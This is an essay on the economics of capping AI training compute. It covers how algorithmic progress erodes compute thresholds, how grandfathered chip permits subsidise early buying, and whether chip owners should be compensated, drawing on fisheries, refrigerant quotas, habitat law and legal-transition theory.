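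Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Proposals with a ban at 10^27 would have allowed all of those models. Under a ban at 10^24, similar capabilities would arrive later, as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in about two and a half years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, this would take a little over four years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the yearly reduction from the models that reached each capability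 level with the least compute. It finds a factor of 16 to 60, which shortens the wait to between thirteen and twenty months.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reads Kaplan's figure as really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter on the same page, Vladimir Nesov, answers that the figure covers most of the year's models and not necessarily the strongest, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right that the figure doesn't settle the matter. It does mean that a limit set with room above today's models buys less than its supporters thought.

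Other evidence suggests that a low limit would hold better than the headline rates imply. Many improvements show their value only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique raises efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Investors limited to smaller runs would gain little from it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested public methods from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is a factor of 44 in six years, or less than two a year. So under a limit on operations, a company would pay for cleaner and better-chosen text at least as eagerly as for new algorithms,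 and a ban on algorithmic research alone would not cover that spending.

Improving algorithms also takes compute, for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under that formula, cutting research from 64% of a company's compute to 15%, with labour unchanged, would slow progress to about half its former rate. So a limit on the research share reduces the reward for better algorithms, whereas a limit on the size of single runs leaves developers free to run as many small experiments as they can afford.

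Better algorithms benefit customers, since a company can serve the same model with fewer chips. But they also reduce the compute needed to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Nobody has a reliable way to pay for the benefit to customers without also paying for the help to training. Without the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch would fall by two-thirds each year, until they had to watch home computers too.

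Lowering the limit in step with progress would protect the cap, but it wouldn't remove the reward for research. A company that improves faster than the industry average would still pull ahead under the new limit, so each company has reason to pay for research even though the industry's combined research only forces the limit down.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. This would limit capability rather than compute, so companies couldn't use better algorithms to get around it. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss alone would therefore steer investment toward reinforcement learning.

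### Factories that may not expand

Chip factories are a different case because one factory could make enough chips to break the cap many times over. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, which covers production, the authorities would presume approval when one member country wants to buy AI chips from another, but not when it wants to buy chip-making equipment. The equipment can produce chips for many years, longer than the few years a chip stays useful. The drafters worry that a country could join, build up a supply chain under the agreement's protection and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement could buy neither chips nor equipment, which gives them a reason to join.

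The draft considers a ban on all new AI chips, in case governments couldn't track them. It favors letting production continue because chips have valuable uses besides AI research, so somebody must keep the factories running.

An owner needs much less income to keep a chip plant open than to justify building one. If a plant costs $20 billion and investors require a 10% return, they must expect at least $2 billion a year in profit, on top of getting their money back, before they will build it. Once it is built, they will keep it open if sales cover wages, materials and replacement parts, plus a normal return on the money spent on those parts. But some of the same production processes can make smartphone chips, so the owner will keep making AI chips only if they pay at least as well.

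CNAS found that in 2026 chip production was overtaking power as the tightest limit on new compute. A cap on the stock of chips would turn that shortage of factories into a surplus. If 70% of the stock is less than a year old, factories made the equivalent of 7 million of the 10 million chips in the past year, but replacement will require only 2 million a year on average, so much of the factories' equipment would be idle.

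A payment might make a difference during the quiet years at the start. A factory owner with hardly any orders for three years could convert or close the plant, leaving nobody ready to make replacement chips when many are needed at once. The profit the owner expects from those later orders may be enough to keep the plant open. If it isn't, paying a few plants a modest retainer would be cheaper than rebuilding them. Regulators could also ask chip owners to stagger their replacements, though this would mean scrapping some chips that still work. Neither measure requires letting factory owners charge as much as buyers will pay for scarce chips.

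### Capacity kept ready for the end of a cap

Many proposed limits are temporary. Larsen and Dean want to use the year their cap might gain to set up a more durable regime. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* delays superintelligence until 2040. The halt in the MIRI draft would last until conditions improved, which might mean a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with a years-long record of success, wide agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. If a cap will one day end, having capacity ready has some value, because society could use better AI sooner once it was safe.

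Companies don't need to be paid to stay ready to resume training after a short pause. Anthropic needs no payment to keep its chips during its delay in pretraining, which Parekh puts at six weeks or more. In the pause that AI Futures Project describes, chips that serve customers can return to training the day the pause ends. AI Futures Project also points out that companies might stockpile training data before a pause and would keep making their models cheaper to run during it. A payment for readiness would add to the reasons companies already have to prepare.

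Over a longer period, chips are the wrong thing to keep. A chip bought in 2029 with a five-year life is gone by 2034 and its replacement by 2039, so neither would last until the end of a delay that runs to 2040. Buildings and power connections last longer. Idle chips are also expensive to hold. At $7,900 per chip per year, a million of them cost $7.9 billion a year. If the chance that the cap ends in a given year is one in ten, an immediate restart would have to be worth $79 billion more than a delayed one to justify the expense.

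A standby payment can also give the owner a reason to want the cap ended. If it covers only storage and upkeep, the owner earns nothing more until the cap ends and $7,900 a chip each year afterwards. With a million chips, the owner would gain $7.9 billion a year from ending the cap, whether or not anyone has shown that ending it is safe. A government could remove this incentive by paying the full $7,900 a chip each year while the cap lasts, but it would then be paying for the chips' whole output while they sat idle.

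The danger is greater between countries. A government with idle chips and a working supply chain can leave the agreement and start training almost immediately. Scher and colleagues already accept some of this risk by leaving the hardware in place, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to contain it. Also paying for spare capacity would allow a faster restart but increase the risk.

Advance notice would provide most of the benefit of reserve capacity. The draft's conditions for lifting the halt would take years to meet, and everyone could see the progress. If governments announced the end of a cap two years ahead, investors would have time to order chips and connect power, and they would do so because they expected customers. A country that broke away from the cap before then would have no reserve capacity to use.

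## Building early to gain a larger share

If a government is going to hand out permits or compensation in proportion to the chips each company holds, a company that expects a cap has a reason to buy more chips before the cap starts. The expected permits or compensation then subsidise the build-up that the cap is meant to prevent. The incentive argument is supposed to support rewards for investment, but here it counts against rewarding investment already made.

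### The hidden subsidy

Let c be the cost of a chip and v its ordinary value, leaving any permit aside. Let p be the probability of a cap, and E the value of the entitlement that each chip brings if the cap arrives. A company that cares only about expected profit keeps buying as long as

c < v + p × E

With a 30% chance of a cap and an entitlement worth $40,000, the expected subsidy p × E is $12,000, or 40% of the price of a $30,000 chip. The company therefore keeps buying until the next chip is worth only $18,000 to it apart from the entitlement, instead of stopping at $30,000. This lowers the minimum rental that justifies buying a chip from $7,900 a year to about $4,700. If the cap is two years away, discounting at 10% a year reduces the subsidy to $9,900.

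An entitlement worth $40,000 is plausible, since a permit could be worth up to $45,800 in the earlier example of a chip that rents for $20,000 a year. If the cap counted chips regardless of speed, a company could even buy obsolete ones for a few thousand dollars each and leave them switched off until it received permits. Counting in H100-equivalents would prevent that.

Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, derive the same condition for pollution and fishing. In their model, firms are unregulated in the first period and may face a permit market in the second. A firm that expects permits in proportion to its past pollution pollutes more in the first period than it would if it expected no regulation. This is consistent with the independence property that Hahn and Stavins describe, because that property concerns only trading after the permits exist, and in the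 case of compute, companies have already bought the extra chips by then.

The $40,000 assumes one permit for every chip. If the government fixes the number of permits in advance, companies compete for shares of a fixed total. Suppose there are 10 million permits and 10 million chips. If companies buy another 2.5 million chips because they expect the cap, they receive only four-fifths of a permit per chip, and the industry has spent $75 billion without gaining any permits. A company that already owns 30% of all chips gains only about 70% as much from buying another as a small company does, because the purchase reduces the permits it receives for the chips it already has. If the government instead sets the cap at however many chips exist at the time, every chip bought early raises the cap.

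Buying chips early can be profitable even when nobody hands out permits. In the earlier example, a cap that fixed the number of chips raised the value of a year-old chip by about $38,300 when owners kept the higher rental. A 30% chance of that gain is worth about $11,500. But a cap that bans the most profitable use lowers the chip's value by $15,600, so a 30% chance of it discourages buying by creating an expected loss of about $4,700 a chip. A promise of full compensation would remove that expected loss.

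### Quotas between states

Governments that expect an international cap face the same choice. Suppose the United States and China each hold 5 million chips and are discussing a treaty that would freeze each country's holdings on the day of signature. If one country adds a million chips before signing, it gains a permanent lead of 6 million to 5 million. If both do, neither gains a lead, and together they have spent $60 billion to raise the total under the cap from 10 million chips to 12 million.

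The entitlement may be worth more to a state than to a company, because a state may be unable to buy permits from a rival later. If a government values one more permitted chip at $100,000 for security reasons, even a 10% chance of a treaty is worth as much to it as a subsidy of $10,000 a chip. Unlike any single company, a government also has some control over the date, because it can drag out the talks while its factories catch up.

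The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down climate-warming refrigerants called HFCs, shows how a generous national baseline can leave room for growth. It required China to hold its HFC use at a baseline level from 2024. According to *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, by the environmental campaign group EIA UK, China's use in 2023 was only 85% of that level, so it could increase its use by almost 18% and still comply. EIA UK attributes this gap to the way the agreement calculates baselines. A deliberate build-up would also leave such a gap, so the cause can't be determined from the figure alone.

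### Fishing boats and refrigerant plants

There is better evidence of a build-up among the companies that make these refrigerants. The baseline depended on the years 2020 to 2022. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes 2019 as a critical year, when some Chinese producers hurried to finish HFC plants to compete for larger quotas. Annual capacity for the refrigerant R32 rose by 80,000 tonnes that year, for R125 by 60,000 and for R134a by 30,000. The producers had already worked under quotas for an older refrigerant, R22, and had seen prices rise when supply ran short. This is a trade magazine's account with no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much capacity they would have built anyway.

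A comparable case is the surf clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast, where American regulators began negotiating tradable quotas in the 1980s. Owners knew that each boat's quota would depend on its past catch. In 2005 the economist Brandt compared this fishery with the one for ocean quahogs, a similar clam from deeper water, where owners expected no such quotas. The number of licensed surf clam boats could not grow, but some had been idle. The median number at work rose from 119 in 1980–84 to 138 during the negotiations of 1985–89, then fell to 56 once owners had their quotas.

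During the negotiations, productivity fell by 5.5% in the surf clam fishery and by 1.2% in the quahog fishery, which Brandt attributes to the returning boats. But surf clam productivity had varied far more from year to year in the early 1980s. Regulators had also cut each boat's permitted hours by 88% between 1983 and 1986, which gave owners another reason to bring idle boats back. The fall to 56 boats is stronger evidence, because it shows that most of the boats were not needed once owners could move quota between boats.

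Other fisheries may have seen no such race. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, could not recall any case where owners had invested in bigger boats to get more quota, and thought the reason was risk. Someone who buys a boat to get a quota may end up with the boat and no quota. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the condition above that buying early isn't worth much when p is small. Sending out a boat you already own also costs far less than building a new one, and most of the extra surf clam boats were ones their owners already had.

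### Acting before a ban

People may act early to avoid a restriction even when they earn no reward for it. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees house a protected bird may lose the right to fell them. In North Carolina, protecting a single colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines, could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Owners could legally avoid the restriction by felling the pines before any woodpeckers arrived.

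*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examined 1,199 forest plots that government surveyors had visited in 1984 and 1990. It compared plots with many woodpecker colonies nearby to plots with few or none, allowing for the age and value of the timber. For a stand of 50-year-old trees, the estimated probability of felling was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies within that distance. Owners near many colonies also felled their trees about three years younger on average. In the area where the birds were most numerous, early felling removed an estimated 2% to 6% of the privately owned pine forest that could have housed the birds.

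The effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles, perhaps because some of those plots were already restricted. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found that owners near the birds were more likely to fell trees. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early felling in the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the area an owner had to protect and had begun offering assurances against further restrictions, so owners had less to gain from felling early.

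A rush can be much faster than this. When North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

These landowners were avoiding a ban, and nobody offered them permits in return for felling their trees. Their behaviour shows that people act on rules that don't yet exist, but it isn't evidence that people would build in the hope of getting a quota. The same is true of companies that stockpile AI chips ahead of export controls. A Chinese company that expects Washington to stop sales of a chip has reason to buy several years' supply while it can, even if all it ever gains is the use of the chips. If a later treaty based quotas on holdings, though, the company would also get a larger quota for its stockpile.

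A compute cap may be harder to avoid by acting early than a habitat rule, because regulators can restrict a chip that is already running but can't restore a pine that has been cut down. Buying chips early helps a company escape a limit on new production, but not a limit on how any chip may be used.

Data centre moratoriums can encourage developers to build early either to avoid the restriction or to gain a larger share, depending on the exemptions. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recounts that New York became the first state to impose one in July 2026. Its governor's order paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, which is enough to power about 50,000 H100s. A developer who expected the order had reason to get a permit first, but only to avoid the pause. Earlier that year, Maine's legislature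 had passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that a draft moratorium in Oldham County, Kentucky, exempted anyone who had already applied for a construction permit. The final version dropped the exemption, and a developer who had applied to build a 100-megawatt site gave up the project. An exemption for applicants gives developers a reason to apply early. If an application costs $1 million and an exempt site is worth $50 million more than a blocked one, applying early pays whenever the chance of a moratorium exceeds 2%. But the Oldham case shows only that the exemption mattered to a developer who had already applied. Showing that developers rush to apply would require comparing applications in the months before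 each moratorium with applications in places where none was expected.

### Making early purchases worth less

Governments can reduce the hidden subsidy by changing what a chip bought today would earn under a future cap. The table uses the same 30% chance of a cap and $40,000 entitlement.

| How the government allocates permits | Expected entitlement from one more chip if a cap comes | Hidden subsidy |
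|---|---|---|
| By holdings when the cap begins | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| The same, but the free share falls by a quarter of its first level each year | $21,900 | $6,600 |
| By holdings at a past date, with a one-in-five chance that the date moves forward | $8,000 | $2,400 |
| By auction | $0 | $0 |

Basing shares on chips held at a past date removes the reward for buying more now, provided investors believe the date won't change. Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, calls this retrospective allocation, in which rights depend on what people did when they could not be sure it would count. When quotas took effect in an American halibut and sablefish fishery in the mid-1990s, only people who had owned or leased boats that landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990 received them. Excluded owners sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the cutoff in 1996, finding that a later one would have encouraged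 people to spend heavily on boats to get quotas.

The method works best the first time. Nash argues that after a few such schemes, sophisticated companies will expect the next one and start building a record before anyone announces it. They may also lobby for whichever years suit them. Nash suggests varying the criteria unpredictably within sensible limits, so that one scheme might use the last three years and another a five-year period that ended three years earlier. This would create some unfairness, as when an owner who happened to fish elsewhere from 1988 to 1990 got no halibut quota despite years of earlier catches.

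An unpredictable baseline date would deter companies from buying extra chips less than it would deter boat owners from catching extra fish. A boat owner who doesn't know which season will count must pay to fish in all of them. But a company that buys a chip with a five-year life holds it on every possible date in those five years, and if the chip sits idle, the only extra cost is storage. Choosing the date at random would deter early chip buying mainly if many of the possible dates have already passed.

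Costello and Grainger doubt that look-back dates still work even for natural resources. They argue that users now expect markets in rights almost everywhere and that governments often lack records of past use. Governments also ignore the advice to base rights on use from before the market was announced. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the first permits, issued in 2005, on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have encouraged firms to emit more in the meantime.

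Records are a smaller problem for AI chips, since Epoch AI has already traced most of them to their owners, but choosing the baseline date is harder. Researchers published detailed proposals for a cap in 2025, so a date before anyone was buying chips in anticipation would have to be earlier, perhaps the end of 2024. At the growth rate Emberson measured, the world then had only about 9% of its current computing capacity. A baseline that old could still settle each company's share of the permits, but it would favour companies that were large in 2024 and shut out those that grew later for ordinary commercial reasons. Governments could avoid most of this by announcing a date now, well before they agree on a cap. Chips bought up to that day in the hope of a quota would count, but later purchases would not. Brandt recommends setting such a date before negotiations start, and giving rights to firms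 rather than to individual boats so that nobody has to keep a boat working just to protect a claim.

Some ways of allocating permits ignore the chips a company already has. With an auction, a company has no reason to buy chips early for the sake of permits. The same is true of equal shares for every company, but these give owners a reason to split one company into several. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes benchmarks as another alternative to grandfathering. A benchmark allocates permits for output at a standard level of efficiency, which existing schemes set at 90% of the average company's efficiency or at the level of the best tenth. This stops a company from gaining permits by being wasteful, but it can still gain them by producing more. Between countries, allocating permits by population would remove the incentive to stockpile, but the country with more chips per person would probably refuse.

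A government that needs owners' support may have to give them some free permits at the start, but it can limit the damage by gradually replacing these with auctioned permits. In the table, owners get their full free share in the first year, three-quarters in the second and nothing by the fifth, which cuts the hidden subsidy by almost half. Some incentive to buy early remains as long as any free permits depend on current holdings.

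Costello and Grainger propose going further and giving fewer permits to firms that used more, which they call reverse-grandfathering. Suppose a government wants companies to act, before any cap exists, as though each chip cost $3,000 more. If companies expect a cap with 30% probability, each chip they own must reduce their future allocation by $10,000. A company that would otherwise receive $1 billion of free permits would then get none once it owned 100,000 chips. A company far above that number has no free permits left to lose, so it can ignore the rule. Costello and Grainger find that the most productive firms are the ones that stop responding to the incentive. In AI, those are likely to be the largest developers, whose purchases matter most to a cap on frontier compute.

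### Whether companies are building for a quota now

Companies can reply that they buy chips to meet customer demand, not in the hope of a quota, and at present this is probably true of most purchases. For an investor who puts the chance of a cap at 2%, the hidden subsidy is $800 a chip, while the rise in contract prices that SemiAnalysis recorded over the winter was worth about $5,700 a chip in a single year. Chip factories are also close to their limits, so extra orders would add few chips at first.

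That reply doesn't justify rewarding companies for the chips they hold. A company that would have bought a million chips anyway may still buy another 50,000 because of a possible quota, even if the quota is a minor motive overall, and a reward that encourages those extra purchases is harmful. If the companies are right that a quota would change nothing, a government that gives them $40,000 a chip is paying for purchases they would have made without it, so the money is wasted, at least as an incentive.

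Data could show how large this effect is. The most direct evidence would be chips that companies buy and hardly use, like the clam boats sent out to build up a record. Monthly figures on each company's purchases and utilisation would reveal them, though delays in connecting power can also leave chips idle. Researchers could look for jumps in orders after events that made a cap seem more likely, such as Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, and for a reversal after Trump rejected it the next day. Orders for ordinary server chips, which a cap on AI compute would not restrict, could serve as a comparison group, as the quahogs did for the clams.

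Such a jump could still come from companies trying to buy before a ban. A baseline date would help separate the two motives. If a government announced that only chips held by the end of March would count towards permits, and that limits on new chips would start a year later, companies hoping for permits would hurry to buy before the end of March and then slow down. Companies worried only about the ban would have no reason to hurry until the limits were close.

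## Whether refusing to pay discourages investment elsewhere

Chip owners can also argue that compensating them would help keep capital cheap in other industries, whatever they do with their chips. If a government caps compute and leaves the owners with the loss, people about to invest in power lines or vaccine plants may wonder whether they are next. They might then demand a higher return or keep their money.

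### The temptation to take returns from finished assets

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains that policies that look best at each moment can still turn out badly because people anticipate them and adjust beforehand. Patents are one of its examples. Once a company has invented a drug, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let anyone make it. But companies that expect this won't pay for research into the next drug. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

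A capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth that people have already built up, is tempting for the same reason but can discourage investment in other assets. The chip that rents for $7,900 a year would keep running even if a government took nearly all of that income, but investors elsewhere might then fear the same treatment. Suppose they come to believe that each year there is a 2% chance that the government will take everything an asset earns from then on. A buyer who wants an average return of 10% would then need about $8,400 a year from the $30,000 chip, 6% more than before. A power line that lasts 40 years would have to earn 21% more, because its owner faces the risk for much longer. Investment in electricity, water and railways would therefore suffer most, although they have nothing to do with AI.

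The government could promise never to refuse to pay again, but it would have the same reason to break that promise once the next group of investors had finished building. Calling the cap a safety rule might not reassure investors, since a government short of money could claim to find a hazard in any profitable industry.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, flood control, suggests the opposite conclusion about compensation. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a government that says it will not bail out flood victims. After a flood, helping them is the better choice, and people who know this from past floods don't believe the warning. If chip owners expect compensation for a cap, they are like people who build beside the river, and paying them encourages others to build where the next restriction is likely. Time inconsistency is a reason for governments to keep their word,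 so it supports payment only if they promised to pay. The nearest thing to such a promise in American law is the constitutional requirement that the government pay for property it takes.

### Kaplow's case against compensation

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, thinks governments should usually let investors bear the losses from new laws. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about government action resembles other business risks, and that markets handle it better than government relief does. His *Transition Policy* (2003) develops the argument in steps, starting with floods.

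A company that must pay for its own flood damage will build less on a flood plain, and it should, because the river will destroy some of what it builds. If the government covers half of any loss, the company ignores that half and builds too much. Private insurance avoids this problem when the insurer can see how much the company has built and charges more for a larger building.

Kaplow's next example is a new law instead of a flood. Suppose a product may turn out to be dangerous, and the government will ban it if it does. Manufacturers who expect to bear the loss will make less of it, and the likelier the danger, the less they will make. Compensation removes this reason to cut back. In the earlier example, a ban on a chip's main use cost its owner $15,600. If a government promised to cover that loss, buyers would go ahead with purchases that the risk had discouraged, even as evidence of the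 danger grew.

Investors may reply that they relied on the law as it stood. Kaplow considers this circular, because whether investors can reasonably expect payment depends on whether governments pay for such losses. Their expectations therefore can't be used to decide which policy is better.

Kaplow also wants governments to treat gains like losses. Suppose a government starts to subsidise counterterrorism research because the threat has grown, but pays only firms that are new to the field. Firms that foresee this have less reason to begin the research early, when it would have been most useful.

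This challenges the earlier conclusion that a government can tax away the whole scarcity rent without discouraging anyone. In the chip example, a limit on the number of chips raised the value of a year-old chip by about $38,300. Suppose a buyer sees a 15% chance of such a limit and a 15% chance of a ban on the chip's main use. If owners keep their gains and bear their losses, the two prospects together add about $3,400 to the chip's value. If the government taxes away the gains but doesn't compensate owners for the losses, the two prospects reduce the chip's value by about $2,300.

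Whether discouraging early chip purchases does any harm depends on how governments set the cap. If they set it at 10 million chips regardless of how many companies have bought, an early purchase only replaces one that somebody would have made later, so society loses nothing after the cap if the tax discourages it. If governments instead set the cap at the number of chips that exist on the day it takes effect, early purchases leave more compute for hospitals and other customers, but they also raise the cap.

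### Seizures, hazards and regulated utilities

All this assumes that the new law is good. If a government bans a useful product by mistake, manufacturers who foresaw the ban will have made too little of it. Kaplow points out that even then, it is better to have built fewer of the machines that the ban makes worthless. Supporters and opponents of a compute cap will still disagree about whether losing frontier investment is good or bad.

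Kaplow argues that a government required to pay for all the damage its laws cause might do too little, because it doesn't collect the benefits of those laws. He is answering the view that compensation would improve laws by making governments consider the damage more carefully. A cap meant to prevent a catastrophe is an extreme case, since the compensation would appear in the budget and the avoided catastrophe would not.

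Kaplow accepts the credibility argument when a government simply takes people's property. In theory, a single seizure of all capital would raise a lot of money and discourage nobody, if it came as a surprise and everyone believed it would never happen again. But Kaplow suspects that a government that tried this would lose more in later investment than it gained. He distinguishes a seizure from an ordinary reform by asking whether it is good for people to see it coming. People who expect the government to seize assets used for crime will buy fewer of them, which is the purpose of the rule, but people who expect it to seize all capital will produce less of everything.

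A limit on training runs passes this test for anyone who believes those runs are dangerous. A tax that took the full $7,900 a year from chips that serve customers would fail it. A government that closed private data centres and used their chips for its own frontier project would also look like an expropriator, because the hazard would remain under a new owner.

Kaplow's case against relief is strongest for newly discovered harms. He thinks it can even be right to penalise past conduct if a product was dangerous all along, because manufacturers who expect penalties have a reason to look for the danger themselves. He makes an exception for harm that begins only when circumstances change, as when an old product interferes with a new technology. Since a frontier cap is mainly meant to prevent harm from future systems, his reasoning gives little support for penalising companies that trained models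 before the cap.

Electricity deregulation is a harder case because regulators may have led utilities to build the inefficient power stations that lose money once competition arrives. A utility that expects such losses has good reason not to build, but it may not have been free to refuse. Kaplow notes that it would at least oppose the plans more strongly if it expected to bear the loss, though he leaves open whether that would stop the regulators. A company that built a data centre on a government's instructions could also argue that it wasn't free to avoid the risk, but a company that built one to win customers could not.

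Kaplow is also more worried about abuse of power when a government singles out one owner or a small group. Only a few companies train frontier models, so any frontier cap will fall mainly on them. But investors in other industries would have more reason for alarm if the government wrote rules specifically for one company's data centres than if it set the same threshold for every company.

### Risks that owners can't insure or predict

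Kaplow relies on markets to spread the risk of new laws, but Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, found that insurers hardly ever cover it. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against a law that has a 1% chance of passing. If the law passes, every customer claims at once, so the insurer must hold the whole $1 billion in reserve. An insurer selling $1 billion of cover against car theft, also with a 1% risk, needs only $12 million, because only a few customers claim in any year. If holding reserves costs 4% a year, the first insurer spends $40 million a year to cover an average loss of $10 million, and few customers would pay enough to cover that.

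Shavell thinks this explains only part of the gap, since reinsurers should be able to spread such risks further. A few exceptions exist, including cover against expropriation by foreign governments. But a compute cap would affect chip owners worldwide on the same day, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to cover.

Shavell concludes that new rules should be somewhat milder than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. Slightly relaxing a rule that is near the ideal strictness does almost no harm, and it spares people some risk they can't insure against. This matters most for owners who have all their wealth in one business. A large company's shareholders can spread their money over many firms, so they need less protection. The people an uncontrolled AI system would harm can't insure themselves either, which is a reason to be careful about relaxing a cap for the owners' sake.

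*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008), an earlier article, gives a different reason to spare existing owners, which is that switching to new equipment costs money. It describes a factory with a five-year-old smoke scrubber. A better model is now on sale, and anyone who builds a new factory should have to install it. The old factory would have to buy a second scrubber for only a small further reduction in smoke, so it may be best to leave it alone.

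The same could be true of monitoring equipment for chips. Suppose a device provides $2,000 worth of added safety and costs $500 to include in a new chip but $5,000 to fit to an old one. Governments should then require it only on new chips. Exempting old chips avoids a net loss of $3,000 per chip, which would justify the exemption even if it encouraged nobody to invest.

However, Shavell's reasoning applies only to durable investments. Companies can change how often they inspect a tank without replacing any equipment, so past practice is no reason to exempt them from a stricter rule. Stopping a large training run is similar, because the chips can do other work. Shavell also warns that exemptions for old power plants have lasted too long, and that owners have kept highly polluting plants running and substantially modified them without losing the exemption.

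The prospect of a loss makes investors behave better only if they also guess the new rule correctly. In Adler's *Legal Transitions* (2003), a planner will revise a list of banned products and fine companies that sold anything on the new list before the change. Companies try to follow the list they expect, but even perfectly rational companies may expect the wrong one because they start with different beliefs than the planner. An AI company that expects a limit on cluster size might spread its chips over many small sites. If the government limits training runs instead, the company will have wasted money and made itself harder to inspect.

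Adler adds that people may strongly dislike retroactive penalties or live in fear of them. A planner has to count these reactions if welfare consists of getting what one prefers. The dislike matters much less if welfare consists of goods such as health and friendship, unless it makes people anxious or angry. A cap that limits only future use would probably provoke less dislike and fear than Adler's fines.

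When investors think a cap is very unlikely, the threat of an unpaid loss hardly affects them. A 2% chance of losing $15,600 is an expected loss of about $310, or 1% of the chip's price. So leaving owners with the loss would have done little to restrain them or to deter useful purchases. This doesn't settle how people who invest after the cap would react to seeing owners bear its costs.

### Broken promises of payment

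Governments often promise money to persuade people to invest, and breaking such a promise is different from restricting a hazard. Logue (1996), in *Tax transitions, opportunistic retroactivity, and the benefits of government precommitment*, compares these incentive subsidies to contracts and argues against Kaplow that governments should honour them in full for everyone who has already invested. If investors don't trust the government to pay, it must offer them an extra amount at the start, which Logue calls a default premium.

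Suppose a government promises a wind farm €100 a year for ten years. Discounted at 5% a year, the promise is worth about €770. If investors see a 5% chance each year that the government will cancel the payments, it is worth only about €600. The government would then have to promise €129 a year to get the same wind farm built.

Kaplow replies that everyone knows a government can repeal a law. A government that wants to bind itself can instead sign a contract, or pay the whole subsidy on the day the wind farm opens. But this argument doesn't help a government that wants to escape a contract it has already signed. If a cap made a government cancel an agreement to buy compute, the supplier's claim would rest on the contract, and refusing to pay would damage the government's credit with its other suppliers.

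European governments have changed renewable energy subsidies after investors had already built plants. *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (Sendstad, Hagspiel and colleagues, 2021) examines how these changes affected investment decisions under the common support schemes in the EU from 2000 to 2017. The study is relevant to Logue's claim about subsidies, but it measures investment in the industry that lost the money, so it can't show whether investors also became wary of telephone networks or housing. A government that cuts payments to existing plants may also be short of money and offer less to new ones, and either would reduce investment even if investors trusted the government as much as before.

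In *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*, Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort find that, in a theoretical model, a higher chance of losing a subsidy leads a firm to invest sooner but on a smaller scale. A rise in new projects just after a threat appears might therefore also mislead, because firms may be rushing to invest before they lose the subsidy rather than acting out of confidence.

Other investors would probably learn less about a government from a compute cap than from a broken promise. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their government is an opportunist, willing to take returns wherever it can. Suppose also that an opportunist would have a 90% chance of capping compute without compensation, while a government that restricts only real hazards would have an 80% chance of doing so, because it believes the danger is real. After seeing the cap, investors should raise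 their estimate from 10% to just 11%. If the government instead stopped paying promised subsidies, which an opportunist would have a 50% chance of doing and the other government a 5% chance, the estimate should rise from 10% to 53%.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on whether investors believe in the hazard. If most of them thought AI was harmless, they would see a cap without compensation as a sign of opportunism. A government could reduce this suspicion without compensating chip owners by publishing its evidence and holding its own laboratories to the same limits.

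### Whether AI investors could see a cap coming

Much of the industry's capacity is too new for its owners to say that they could not have foreseen a cap. Growth figures suggest that about 70% of AI computing capacity is less than a year old. If so, companies installed most of it after researchers published detailed proposals for a cap in 2025. Publicly traded companies must also disclose the main risks to their business. A securities filing that mentioned limits on compute would show that the company had considered them, but it would be weak evidence that the share price reflected them, because lawyers list remote risks too.

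Interest rates are better evidence, because lenders lose money when they misjudge a risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the company that rents them stops paying. Another $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. A company created for this purpose buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

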